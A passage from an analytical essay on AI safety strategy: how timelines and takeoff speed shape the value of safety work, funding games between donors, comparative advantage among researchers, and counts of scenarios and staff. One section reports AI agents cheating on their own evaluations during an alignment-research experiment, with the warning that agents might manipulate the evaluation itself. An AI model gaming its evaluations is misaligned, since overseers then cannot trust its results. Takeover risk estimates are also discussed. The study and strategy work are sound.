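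If AI comes later, people have longer to accumulate money, recruits and understanding. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. But growth also makes the late scenario less neglected. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar that grows sixfold has the same value as before when the total it is added to also grows sixfold. Growth can therefore cancel the early scenario's advantage of being more neglected, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, but doesn't by itself make the late scenario better.

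Forethought's less familiar point is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. To estimate how well it would go, two contributors each multiplied four probabilities:

- no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost all the world's resources;
- no other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, ruins the future;
- enough of the people with power have good enough values;
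- people neither go badly wrong when they reflect on their values nor fail to reconcile competing ones.

The first contributor's figures for 2027 were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | First contributor | Second contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario on the first set of estimates, and 54% more on the second. If both scenarios are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 points on the first set of estimates, or 1.5 on the second. The 2027 scenario does worse mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and the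 2045 scenario does worse mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to have more influence.

These numbers aren't robust. The first contributor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, although this doesn't change the ranking. Forethought warns that the same people might have ranked 2027 first on a different day. Its general point still holds, because the benefit of avoiding a takeover depends on what happens afterwards.

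Other work aims to improve futures in which people avoid an AI takeover, for example by preventing coups. This work helps only if they do avoid one, which Forethought expects to be more likely if AI arrives late. If the chance were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 scenario, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much in the later one. One reason to favor the earlier scenario is that safety researchers have close ties to today's leading AI companies and would probably have less influence if a government or a Chinese company led instead.

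Forethought's recommendations differ by type of work:

| Type of work | Timelines with the most leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work on preventing takeover, by experienced people who can start immediately | The shorter end of 2–10 years | They can reduce the risk by more |
| Funding work on preventing takeover | The longer end of 2–10 years, around 2035 | It takes time to spend large sums well |
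| Improving the future if there is no takeover | More than 10 years, for example 2045 | The work is less likely to be wasted |

The recommendations leave out probability, so they aren't enough on their own to choose a scenario. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is six times as likely as the 2045 one should work on 2045 only if their leverage there is more than six times as high. Many people who believe the forecast by Lifland and colleagues would therefore have reason to work on earlier scenarios than Forethought's ranges suggest.

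### Takeoff speed and future helpers

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022) that this speed affects who will do safety research. In a fast takeoff, the danger is not much more obvious beforehand than it is now, so the people who already worry about it have to do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems cause visible problems first, and many others join in. Shlegeris argued that people working on safety today should, in that case, look for work those others will leave undone.

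In Cotton-Barratt's terms, a slow takeoff raises *r*. Suppose people who are already worried will do 5,000 researcher-years of work on a problem, and a slow takeoff leads companies and governments to add 45,000. An extra researcher-year today is then worth a tenth as much as in a fast takeoff.

The newcomers won't spread evenly across problems, though. Companies have good reason to fix faults that customers notice, but less reason to study a danger that appears only in much more capable systems. If all 45,000 researcher-years go to visible faults, early work on that danger keeps its full value. Today's researchers can also prepare for the newcomers, for example by writing a textbook. If it saved each of 10,000 new researchers one week, it would save about 200 researcher-years.

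Early arrival and fast takeoff probably go together. Forethought gives two reasons. First, software improvements can feed back into AI progress faster than improvements in chip production, and they are likely to be the first that AI can make without help. Second, whatever makes progress difficult would both delay AI's arrival and slow its later advance. If so, early scenarios leave less time for research and have fewer people joining later to do it, which strengthens Cotton-Barratt's case for working on them. But the link is only a tendency, and someone who expects AI soon but a slow takeoff should still expect a lot of help.

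### Research by AI systems

AI systems may provide much of that help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and helping with harmful requests disguised to get past safety training.

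For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score on several public tests. It then saw the other agents' results and tried again. The researchers kept one test hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on that test. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

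Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents found a method that beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best score was partly luck because it came from about 150 attempts. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the human proposals. However, the human figure is an average, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

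The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while the researchers cost $150 an hour. For $600,000, a funder could buy 4,000 hours of human work or 150,000 hours of agent work.

The agents could make progress only on faults that somebody already knew how to measure. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues warn that agents trying harder to avoid detection might manipulate the evaluation itself.

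In Cotton-Barratt's model, AI labour adds to *r* just before dangerous AI arrives. Its effect on the choice between early and late scenarios depends on how long people can use capable AI before it becomes dangerous. Suppose, as before, that people will do 1,000 years of work before an early arrival and 10,000 before a late one. If AI adds the equivalent of 20,000 years in both cases, the totals become 21,000 and 30,000. The late scenario then has 1.4 times as much total work as the early one, down from 10 times. With the other median estimates unchanged, work on the early scenario goes from three times as valuable as work on the late one to half as valuable.

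If takeoff is fast in the early scenario, AI might add only 1,000 years there. The totals are then 2,000 and 30,000, and work on the early scenario becomes five times as valuable. Forethought expects roughly this, with little time to use AI researchers if AI arrives in 2027 and more if it arrives later. That is another reason for funders to favour later scenarios, since they could hire AI researchers instead of finding and training people.

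AI labour has a clearer effect on the choice of problem. It reduces the value of human work on measurable faults, because agents can soon do that work cheaply. Work on problems that nobody can yet measure loses much less value, so it becomes relatively more valuable whatever the timeline. Building a good test for such a problem also lets agents work on it. Anthropic has published the software that runs its agents, so other laboratories can use such tests too.

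### Planning for close calls

Some people propose planning for futures in which both success and disaster are plausible. Extra work matters most in those futures, just as a vote matters most in a close election. It achieves little if disaster is almost certain whatever anyone does, and it isn't needed if success is almost certain.

The value of working on a scenario depends on how much the work would raise the chance of success in it, as well as on how likely the scenario is. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI safety is hopeless, a 40% chance that it is easy and a 20% chance that it could go either way. If a project raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points in the hopeless and easy scenarios but by one percentage point in the third, the third accounts for about 96% of the project's expected value.

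The value of planning for a particular arrival date depends on how likely that date is and how much the work would raise the chance of success if it occurred. That increase may be small in a future that would probably have gone well anyway, so the best date to plan for can differ from the date that is most likely if everything turns out well. Suppose early arrival has a 70% chance and people succeed in 10% of those futures, while late arrival has a 30% chance and people succeed in 60%. About 72% of successful futures then involve late arrival. But if a project would raise the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points in the early scenario and 0.3 points in the late one, its expected benefit is almost four times as large in the early scenario.

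The variant also encourages wishful thinking. A researcher whose project needs ten years may assume that governments will agree to a pause, that developers will comply and that today's methods will still apply. If each assumption has a 30% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is less than 3%. The project may still be worthwhile, but any estimate of its value has to account for that low probability.

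Many hopeful scenarios also depend on somebody securing extra time, for example by negotiating a treaty. If everybody assumes there will be a treaty, nobody will work to negotiate one. A researcher who counts on that time is free-riding on the people who would have to secure it, which is reasonable only if enough of them are already trying.

### Funders who control only part of the budget

Funders also have to decide when to spend. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, spending now makes it more likely that enough research exists if AI arrives soon, while investing the money first pays for more research in total. Finding the best spending schedule would be an optimisation problem if one funder controlled all the money for AI safety, but with several funders it becomes a game theory problem, because each has to consider how the others will respond.

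The same is true when funders choose between scenarios. Suppose two funders have $100 million each and returns are logarithmic. The first gives early arrival a 70% chance, and the second gives it 60%. The first puts all its money into the early scenario. The second wants the total split 60 to 40, so it adds $20 million to the early scenario and puts $80 million into the late one. The second funder therefore spends most of its money on the scenario it considers less likely, and a 10-point difference in their estimates leads to very different grants.

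Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, shows a similar pattern over time. He models two donors to a public good who differ only in patience, meaning how little they discount later benefits. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient donor pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient donor starts spending only after that.

When returns are logarithmic, the switch happens after *t* years, where

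*t* = ln(1 + *k* × B₁d₁/(B₂d₂)) / d₁

Here B₁ and d₁ are the impatient donor's budget and discount rate, and B₂ and d₂ are the patient donor's. If the donors commit to their plans at the same time, *k* is 1. If the patient donor can respond to what the impatient one does, *k* is e^(d₂/d₁ − 1), which is less than 1, so the switch comes sooner.

A disagreement about AI timelines can have the same effect as the difference in discount rates between Trammell's donors. A donor who sees a 20% chance each year that AI will arrive and make further spending useless has the same reason to hurry as one with a 20% discount rate. Suppose one donor puts the yearly chance at 20%, another at 4%, and each has $1 billion. The switch comes after about nine years if they commit at the same time, and after about six if the second donor can respond.

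The first donor gains from this. On its own it would start by spending $200 million a year, but because it knows the second donor will take over, it starts at about $290 million. The second donor would have started at $40 million a year on its own, but now spends nothing for six years. If the second donor gave more in the early years, the first could save more of its own money. A calculation that treated the first donor's spending as fixed would miss this response.

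The comparison with AI is loose, because in Trammell's model each year's spending does good in that year, whereas safety research accumulates. The model still shows why a donor who holds money back may be acting sensibly. Trammell finds that if a patient donor's share of the total budget is tiny, a rule forcing it to spend a minimum each year can be almost as bad for it as losing its entire budget.

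Both donors could do better by cooperating. In the example, total spending falls by more than half when the second donor takes over, so a dollar does more good just after the switch than just before it. Both would gain if the first donor saved some of its money until after the switch and the second did not cut its spending in response. Trammell shows that the donors can sustain arrangements like this without a binding contract, as long as each can see what the other spends and respond if the other breaks the arrangement.

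## When to work on a future one thinks unlikely

A researcher may be more productive in a scenario she thinks unlikely. Whether she should work on it depends on how large that advantage is, how unlikely the scenario is and whether other people will adjust their plans.

### One person choosing alone

Suppose, as before, that one of two scenarios will come about and that work on either is useless in the other. If a researcher ignores how other people might respond to her choice, the expected value of her work on a scenario is her output there multiplied by her credence in it. She should therefore choose the less likely scenario only if

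(output on the unlikely scenario) / (output on the likely one) > (credence in the likely scenario) / (credence in the unlikely one)

The right-hand side is the odds against the less likely scenario. The table shows how much more productive a researcher has to be in that scenario before working on it becomes the better choice.

| Credence in the less likely scenario | Break-even ratio of output |
|---|---|
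| 40% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |

A slight advantage in skill matters only to people who are nearly undecided, but large advantages are common because some work takes years of preparation. In the 2017 talk *What does and doesn't AI mean for effective altruism*, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that someone who plans to finish a computer science degree and a doctorate before starting research will be too late if AI arrives within ten years. Such a student might produce almost nothing useful in that scenario, so she could reasonably prepare for a later one even if she thought early arrival was 80% likely. Cotton-Barratt expected people to differ most in their leverage over early arrival, since a few already hold positions from which they can affect it.

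The rule assumes that a unit of work is worth the same in both scenarios. If the unlikely scenario is so neglected that each unit achieves twice as much there, the productivity ratio a researcher needs is halved. At a credence of 20%, she would have to be twice as productive in that scenario instead of four times.

She should also compare the best job she could do in each scenario, not just her current job. *Longtermists should work on AI* makes a similar point about choosing between causes. It argues that poor fit is rarely a good reason to stay out of AI, because the field needs a wide range of skills, including communications and community building. It says that even most biologists who share its longtermist aims should switch to AI. If that is right, many people overestimate how much their training ties them to one scenario.

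### Ana and Ben

Two researchers can sometimes do better than this rule allows. Suppose Ana expects AI soon and Ben doesn't, but each is more productive when working on the scenario they think unlikely.

| | Credence in short timelines | Output on short timelines | Output on long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 4 units | 10 units |
| Ben | 30% | 6 units | 5 units |

Ana is 2.5 times as productive on long timelines as on short ones, but given her beliefs, she would have to be four times as productive to choose them. Ben is 1.2 times as productive on short timelines as on long ones, but he would have to be 2.3 times as productive to choose them. If each acts alone, Ana works on short timelines and Ben on long ones. The world then has 4 units of useful work if AI arrives soon and 5 if it arrives late.

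If they swap, their combined work is worth 6 units if AI arrives soon and 10 if it arrives late. The swap is better in both futures, so Ana and Ben can both approve of it without changing their beliefs about when AI will arrive. By Ana's beliefs, the expected value of their combined work rises from 4.2 to 6.8 (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10). By Ben's, it rises from 4.7 to 8.8.

They may still fail to swap. The table gives the expected value of each arrangement, first by Ana's beliefs and then by Ben's.

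| | Ben works on short timelines | Ben works on long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana works on short timelines** | Ana 8.0, Ben 3.0 | Ana 4.2, Ben 4.7 |
| **Ana works on long timelines** | Ana 6.8, Ben 8.8 | Ana 3.0, Ben 10.5 |

Once Ben has moved to short timelines, Ana would rather join him than keep her side of the bargain, because she values joining him at 8.0 and keeping the bargain at 6.8. Ben faces the same temptation once Ana has moved to long timelines. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither is selfish and both want AI to go well.

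*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a dilemma of this kind between two friends, Thomas and Lél, who are choosing where to have lunch. Both would like to meet for curry. But Thomas believes that great happiness would follow if he went to the pizza restaurant alone, and great suffering if Lél went alone, while Lél believes the opposite. So they both go for pizza, which each considers worse than meeting for curry. They have the same values, and this result comes entirely from their different beliefs about the facts.

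Ana therefore needs some reason to think that Ben will switch if she does. If he stays on long timelines, her move lowers the expected value from 4.2 to 3.0 by her own beliefs. Switching is worthwhile for her if the chance that he follows is above about 32%. For Ben, the threshold is about 29%. Friends or colleagues could easily trust each other that much, but strangers who never discuss their plans could not.

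Ana and Ben could reduce the risk by swapping one short project at a time. 80,000 Hours describes tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The most successful program cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move. Ana and Ben could do much the same with three-month projects, but not with a career change that takes four years of training, because one of them would find out too late that the other had backed out.

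The temptation to back out also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the value of work on each scenario is the square root of the total output there. The swap is then worth 2.59 by Ana's beliefs, and joining Ben on short timelines is worth only 2.53, so she has no reason to break the agreement. Neither does Ben. The original arrangement is also stable, since neither would gain by moving alone, but they can leave it just by talking and agreeing to swap. In a large field, two people's work hardly affects the returns to further effort, so they are again tempted to back out and need to trust each other.

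The swap also requires that Ben's six units can replace Ana's four. If Ana's work on short timelines consists of advising a laboratory director who trusts nobody else, Ben's experiments may be no substitute. Ben's findings also have to reach the people who need them. If his employer keeps them secret, the world loses Ana's four units and gets little in return.

Finally, each has to stay motivated while preparing for a future they think unlikely. If doubt reduced both people's output by a third, the swap would produce 4 units for short timelines, no more than before, and about 6.7 for long ones. If doubt reduced their output by more than about 38%, the swap would be worse than the original arrangement, judged by Ana's beliefs.

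### How beliefs and skills shape each other

Ana and Ben are probably unusual, because people's skills more often suit the scenario they think likely. Choosing training to suit one's forecast is sensible, but the training may also affect the forecast. A researcher learns the arguments for the scenario her work addresses, works with colleagues who accept them, and would be disappointed to find the arguments wrong.

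A researcher can count her skill twice if her training both makes her more productive in one scenario and raises her credence in it. Suppose she can produce 8 units of work on short timelines or 4 on long ones. If she gives short timelines a credence of 40%, work on them is worth 3.2 and work on long timelines is worth 2.4. If long timelines are so neglected that each unit is worth twice as much there, the second figure rises to 4.8 and she should switch. But if her training has pushed her credence in short timelines up to 60%, the figures are 4.8 for short timelines and 3.2 for long ones, and she keeps working on short timelines.

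As a precaution, a researcher can write down a forecast before considering which scenario would suit her, then compare it with the forecasts of people trained in other fields. She could also decide in advance what evidence would make her leave her scenario. Shlegeris (2020), in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, recommends writing out every step of the argument for one's work and putting question marks beside the steps one cannot yet defend. He told his audience that he would give AI safety a lower priority if he expected whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer) to arrive before advanced AI.

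People can also misjudge their skills. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* warns that people tend to compare themselves with their immediate friends. A good programmer whose friends are all excellent programmers may wrongly conclude that the field doesn't need her. Cotton-Barratt advised people considering technical research to ask others whether they were suited to it, because some people are much more self-confident than others.

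### Own credence, pooled credence or a coordinator

A researcher could choose which scenario to work on by using her own probability estimates, using estimates pooled from many people's forecasts, or following a coordinator who assigns people to scenarios. The best method depends on whether people differ in their beliefs, their skills or both.

The table compares the methods for 100 researchers. In the first two columns of results, each researcher considers only her own output and ignores crowding. The pooled credence is a simple average. The coordinator uses the same average but allows for logarithmic returns, which made a 70–30 split best in the earlier example.

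| The 100 researchers | Own credence | Pooled credence | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skills, and all give short timelines 70% | 100 on short, 0 on long | 100 on short, 0 on long | 70 on short, 30 on long |
| Equal skills, with half giving short timelines 80% and half 30% | 50 on short, 50 on long | 100 on short, 0 on long | 55 on short, 45 on long |
| 50 people like Ana and 50 like Ben | Anas on short, Bens on long | Bens on short, Anas on long | Bens on short, Anas on long |

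If all researchers assign 70% credence to the same scenario and each works on the likelier one, nobody works on the other. Averaging their credences doesn't help, because they already agree. In a group whose disagreement happens to spread people across both scenarios, averaging can make coverage worse by moving everyone to the short-timelines scenario.

That spread was lucky, because when people each work on the scenario they think more likely, the division of effort depends on how many are on each side of 50%, not on how confident they are. If 90 people gave short timelines 51% and ten gave them 49%, effort would be divided 90 to 10, even though they all thought the scenarios almost equally likely.

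Pooling works much better when people differ in skill. Ana and Ben's average credence in short timelines is 55%. At that credence, Ana would choose to work on long timelines if she were just 1.2 times as productive there, and she is 2.5 times as productive. After pooling, Ben thinks short timelines are likelier, and he is also better at that work. Each therefore chooses the work that the swap would have required, without bargaining. A hundred such people would produce 300 units for short timelines and 500 for long ones, instead of 200 and 250.

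If Ana and Ben both adopt the average as their own belief, the temptation to back out also disappears. Greaves and colleagues prove that when people have the same credences and values and all maximise expected value, nobody can do better by unilaterally leaving the best joint arrangement. But if Ana still believes the probability is 80% and only agrees to act as if it were 55%, she is making the same bargain as before and still has to trust Ben to keep it.

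Averaging forecasts is useful only if they contain separate evidence. Suppose Ana tells Cate that AI will arrive soon, and Ben then hears it from both of them. He may count two opinions where there is only one. 80,000 Hours describes this mechanism, an information cascade, in its discussion of how reputations spread. Cotton-Barratt recommends that people give their real reasons for a belief, even if the reason is that they read it in a blog post by someone they consider clever. Ben could then see that he has only one source. Shlegeris similarly distinguishes learning to predict what an expert would say from judging the expert's individual arguments for oneself. People who only learn to predict the expert add nothing new to a pool of forecasts. A researcher can contribute more by telling others what she would believe from the evidence alone, even if she then acts on the average.

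A coordinator can consider crowding and skill together, but would need to know how good everyone is at everything. 80,000 Hours considers such a complete plan impractical. Nobody knows the ideal allocation, some people won't change jobs, and when the existing allocation is far from ideal, one person's best move may not be to the job she would have under the ideal plan. A coordinator's mistakes would also affect everyone at once. If a coordinator wrongly gave long timelines a credence of 2%, the whole field might stop working on them. 80,000 Hours notes that fewer decision-makers can coordinate more easily but bring less diversity of opinion, and that combining several people's judgements is typically more accurate.

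Cotton-Barratt recommended a compromise in his 2017 talk. Researchers would discuss as a group how likely each scenario is, how much leverage they have over it and how quickly returns diminish, but each would then choose which gap to fill. This requires less information than a central plan and still directs people to scenarios they would neglect if they considered only their own forecasts.

Cotton-Barratt also thought most projects should have one main scenario in mind, because people who vaguely plan to be useful in every future miss opportunities they would notice only by considering a particular one. But the project should not do damage in the other scenarios. He gave the example of someone who prepares for early arrival by telling everyone that AI will definitely come within five years. If it takes 25, people may have stopped listening by the time it matters. Researchers who work on a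 future they doubt can avoid this by saying how likely they think it is.

### Comparative advantage in career advice

80,000 Hours has turned these ideas into career advice, mainly for effective altruists. It illustrates comparative advantage with two people, Carlie and Dave, who can each work in research or outreach.

| | Impact in research | Impact in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
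| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both, both should work there, for a total of 11. If each field needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 instead of the 6 they would achieve the other way round. Dave is worse at research than at outreach, and worse at research than Carlie, but he gives up only 3 units by doing it, while she would give up 5.

This advice depends on Dave's willingness to move. If he will take the outreach job regardless, Carlie adds nothing there and should do research. 80,000 Hours therefore tells people to start with the job where they would have the most impact if nobody else changed plans. It then advises giving weight to comparative advantage if others are likely to respond to their choice, if roles have diminishing returns or depend on one another, and if the group's skills are a poor match for its needs.

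80,000 Hours used the method in its early days. Benjamin Todd and a colleague, Matt, were each considering whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and help fund it. They thought Todd would be better at running it and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive and Matt became a donor. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that other considerations, such as which jobs they would enjoy, also affected the decision. They were well placed to make such a choice because there were only two of them, they knew each other and they were comparing the same two roles.

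80,000 Hours gives a second example, closer to working on an unlikely future. A doctor may think AI is a greater danger than pandemics but still do more good by working on pandemics, because few people in her community have medical training. Greg Lewis, who studied medicine, chose to work on biological risks partly for this reason. *Longtermists should work on AI* gives nearly the opposite advice, and the disagreement is largely about how much medical training would be wasted in an AI job.

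In the forum comment *With regards to “following your comparative advantage”*, a physician who was considering retraining for AI safety argued that organisations should promote comparative advantage as a norm, but that an individual has much less reason to follow it. She imagined two people who are each trained for the cause the other considers 1,000 times as urgent. Both would be happier with the overall result if they stayed in their own fields than if both switched. In practice, she wrote, such a person will seldom find someone facing the opposite decision at the same time, so staying put won't cause anyone else to work on the cause she favours. A reply largely agreed, and advised people to follow comparative advantage only to the extent that the community shares their values and responds to their choices.

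The objection is weaker for scenarios than for causes. No realistic difference in skill can outweigh a factor of 1,000, but Ana's and Ben's beliefs require ratios of only 4 and 2.3. Moderate differences in skill or crowding can be enough to change their choices without a partner. Suppose so many people already work on short timelines that a unit of work on long timelines is worth twice as much. By Ana's own beliefs, her work is then worth 4.0 on long timelines and 3.2 on short ones, so she should switch whatever Ben does.

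*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* makes a different criticism. It was written by a recruiter for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. The recruiter had met candidates who were the best in the world at running their employer's obscure database and who concluded that they should keep doing it. These candidates had considered what they could supply but not what anyone needed. An organisation may gain more from a mediocre graphic designer than the world gains from a superb database specialist. The recruiter thinks the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them, because a candidate seldom knows who else is available, whereas a hiring manager does. The post advises candidates to apply and let the manager compare them.

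One reader thought of himself as a better software engineer than writer, but most of his applications for engineering jobs had failed, and he had won small prizes for writing. He wondered whether his comparative advantage lay outside engineering because the community already had so many engineers.

*Comparative advantage in the talent market* also treats scarcity as decisive. In its example, a biologist who is also an experienced campaigner against factory farming should normally develop meat substitutes and leave campaigning to someone with less experience. But if there were plenty of capable researchers and too few campaigners, both should campaign. Similarly, if dozens of other people could do Ana's long-timeline work equally well and nobody else could do her short-timeline work, the ten units would be a poor measure of what the world would gain from her switching.

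80,000 Hours deals with the lack of information in much the same way as its critic at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It suggests asking hiring managers how valuable a candidate would be, how valuable the next-best applicant would be and what the other applicants would do if they didn't get the job. It is also unsure how important comparative advantage is in large groups, where returns diminish little from one worker to the next. A hiring manager's answers only partly help someone choosing a scenario, because a manager at a laboratory preparing for 2027 can tell her whether other applicants could do the job but may not know who is preparing for 2045.

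### Wanting to make the difference oneself

So far, Ana and Ben have wanted the world to be as well prepared as possible, regardless of who does the work. Many people also want to make a difference themselves, and Greaves and colleagues show that this desire can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, Abdullah and Jacinta see a child drowning in a pond, and only one of them can go in. Abdullah could rescue the child more efficiently, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer.

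A researcher with Jacinta's motive would reject the swap because it lowers each person's own expected output. Ana's falls from 3.2 units on short timelines to 2.0 on long ones, and Ben's falls from 3.5 to 1.8. Each would feel less useful, although both would expect their combined work to be much more valuable.

Wanting to make a difference does not always have this effect. Ana could compare each outcome with what would happen if she did nothing. Suppose Ben would then continue working on long timelines, which is worth 1.0 by her beliefs. If she works on short timelines, the total rises to 4.2, a difference of 3.2. If she makes the swap, it rises to 6.8, a difference of 5.8, because she now counts the work Ben does as a result of their agreement. By this measure she should agree to the swap.

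Even this motive can produce strange wishes. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who hopes that a landslide is severe because he would then save six people instead of two, even though many more would die. A researcher who has spent years preparing for early AI might similarly hope that it comes early, so that her work matters. That hope might affect her forecast, and with it her advice to others.

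The motive does the most harm when people are also afraid of achieving nothing. Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely. A specialist produces 4 units of work in the scenario she prepares for and none in the other, while a generalist produces 1.9 in either. Specialising has a slightly higher expected value, 2 against 1.9, but also a 50% chance of producing nothing. Two people who dislike that risk may both become generalists and produce 3.8 units between them. If they had specialised in different scenarios, they would have produced 4 units whichever scenario occurred. Greaves and colleagues give an equivalent example about saving lives, in which two people's caution about their own impact leaves the world worse off whatever happens.

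Unknown probabilities can have the same effect. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. One ball is drawn from each urn. Two people each choose an urn to bet on, one betting on red and the other on black. A win on the known urn saves ten lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more. Each person may prefer the known urn because its odds are clear. But if both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins whatever the mixture, so they are certain to save more lives than if both had chosen the known urn. Nobody knows the odds of early AI either, so a researcher may avoid specialising because she cannot tell how likely her work is to matter, even when a colleague is covering the other scenario.

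Greaves and colleagues do not claim that such motives are always wrong. They suggest that people may want a more meaningful life, which is different from wanting a better world. That wish may be useful if it keeps Ana working hard on a future she thinks unlikely. She could also judge her work together with Ben's. Greaves and colleagues note that this kind of failure cannot occur within a group whose members are cautious about the difference they make together, rather than the difference each makes alone. They add that it is hard to see why the group should include only two people rather than everyone.

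## Where people and money go: counts and surveys

To find a neglected scenario, a researcher needs a list of scenarios and a rough estimate of how much work is going into each. Several groups have published such lists. Others have counted safety researchers, papers and grants, but by topic or employer, not by scenario.

### Three lists of scenarios

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sorts futures by how governments respond to advanced AI. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes four scenarios and lists about 400 research questions.

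| Scenario | What happens | Work it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them | Designing controls on specialised chips, working out which computers to monitor, planning for emergencies |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide | Measuring the American lead, merging companies' projects, recognising when the race has become too dangerous |
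| Light-Touch | Companies keep developing AI with little government intervention | Protecting model weights from theft, making companies more transparent, reducing racing between them |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them | Finding out whether sabotage would work, whether it would escalate, and how to replace it with an agreement |

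The team rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the threat of sabotage and high in the other two scenarios. It favours a halt and devotes most of the agenda to it, but concedes that a halt would be hard to achieve and might have to last decades.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts futures by how much political will there is to make AI safe. Less political will means less time for safety work before AI becomes extremely capable.

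| Plan | Who acts | Time or resources for safety | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety research during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Reducing misalignment quickly, then handing over to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | A little computing power | Getting useful research out of AI systems and preparing for a handover |
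| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Building political will |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. Changing which plan the world follows could also be valuable. By these estimates, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely would cut the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points.

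A third list sorts futures by timeline and by how hard alignment turns out to be, and matches them to three strategies. Under cooperative development, countries regulate AI together, and trustworthy developers build systems that protect everyone from dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance takes control of its AI laboratories and races to get ahead. Under a global moratorium, countries jointly slow or pause the most advanced work.

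| | AI in under 5 years | AI in 5–20 years | AI in more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| **Alignment is moderately hard** | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stricter rules, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| **Alignment is very hard** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

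These matches assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no other reason to prefer one of them. Someone who thinks a race would lead to war should give strategic advantage less weight throughout. Governments could also abandon some strategies more easily than others. Cooperating countries can tighten their rules until they amount to a moratorium, but countries that have been racing will find it much harder to start cooperating.

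The three lists divide the future differently. Plans C, D and E could all occur in the Light-Touch scenario, for example, so a count of people preparing for Light-Touch would not show how many are preparing for Plan D.

### Counting researchers and papers

One of the most detailed public headcounts dates from September 2025. Its compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then used their websites to estimate how many full-time staff worked on safety. The total was about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022, the same person had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

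The largest technical employers on the list include Britain's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), METR (31) and Google DeepMind (30). Among non-technical employers, the European AI Office has 50 people and the Centre for the Governance of AI has 40.

The list overcounts some groups and undercounts others. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, while a member of the centre puts the number at about 18. It gives a Cambridge research centre 25 people, though one of its researchers thinks only about a quarter of its work is relevant. It includes one organisation twice and omits several Chinese groups, as well as academics who study AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation. It also assigns each employer only one research area, so all 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers.

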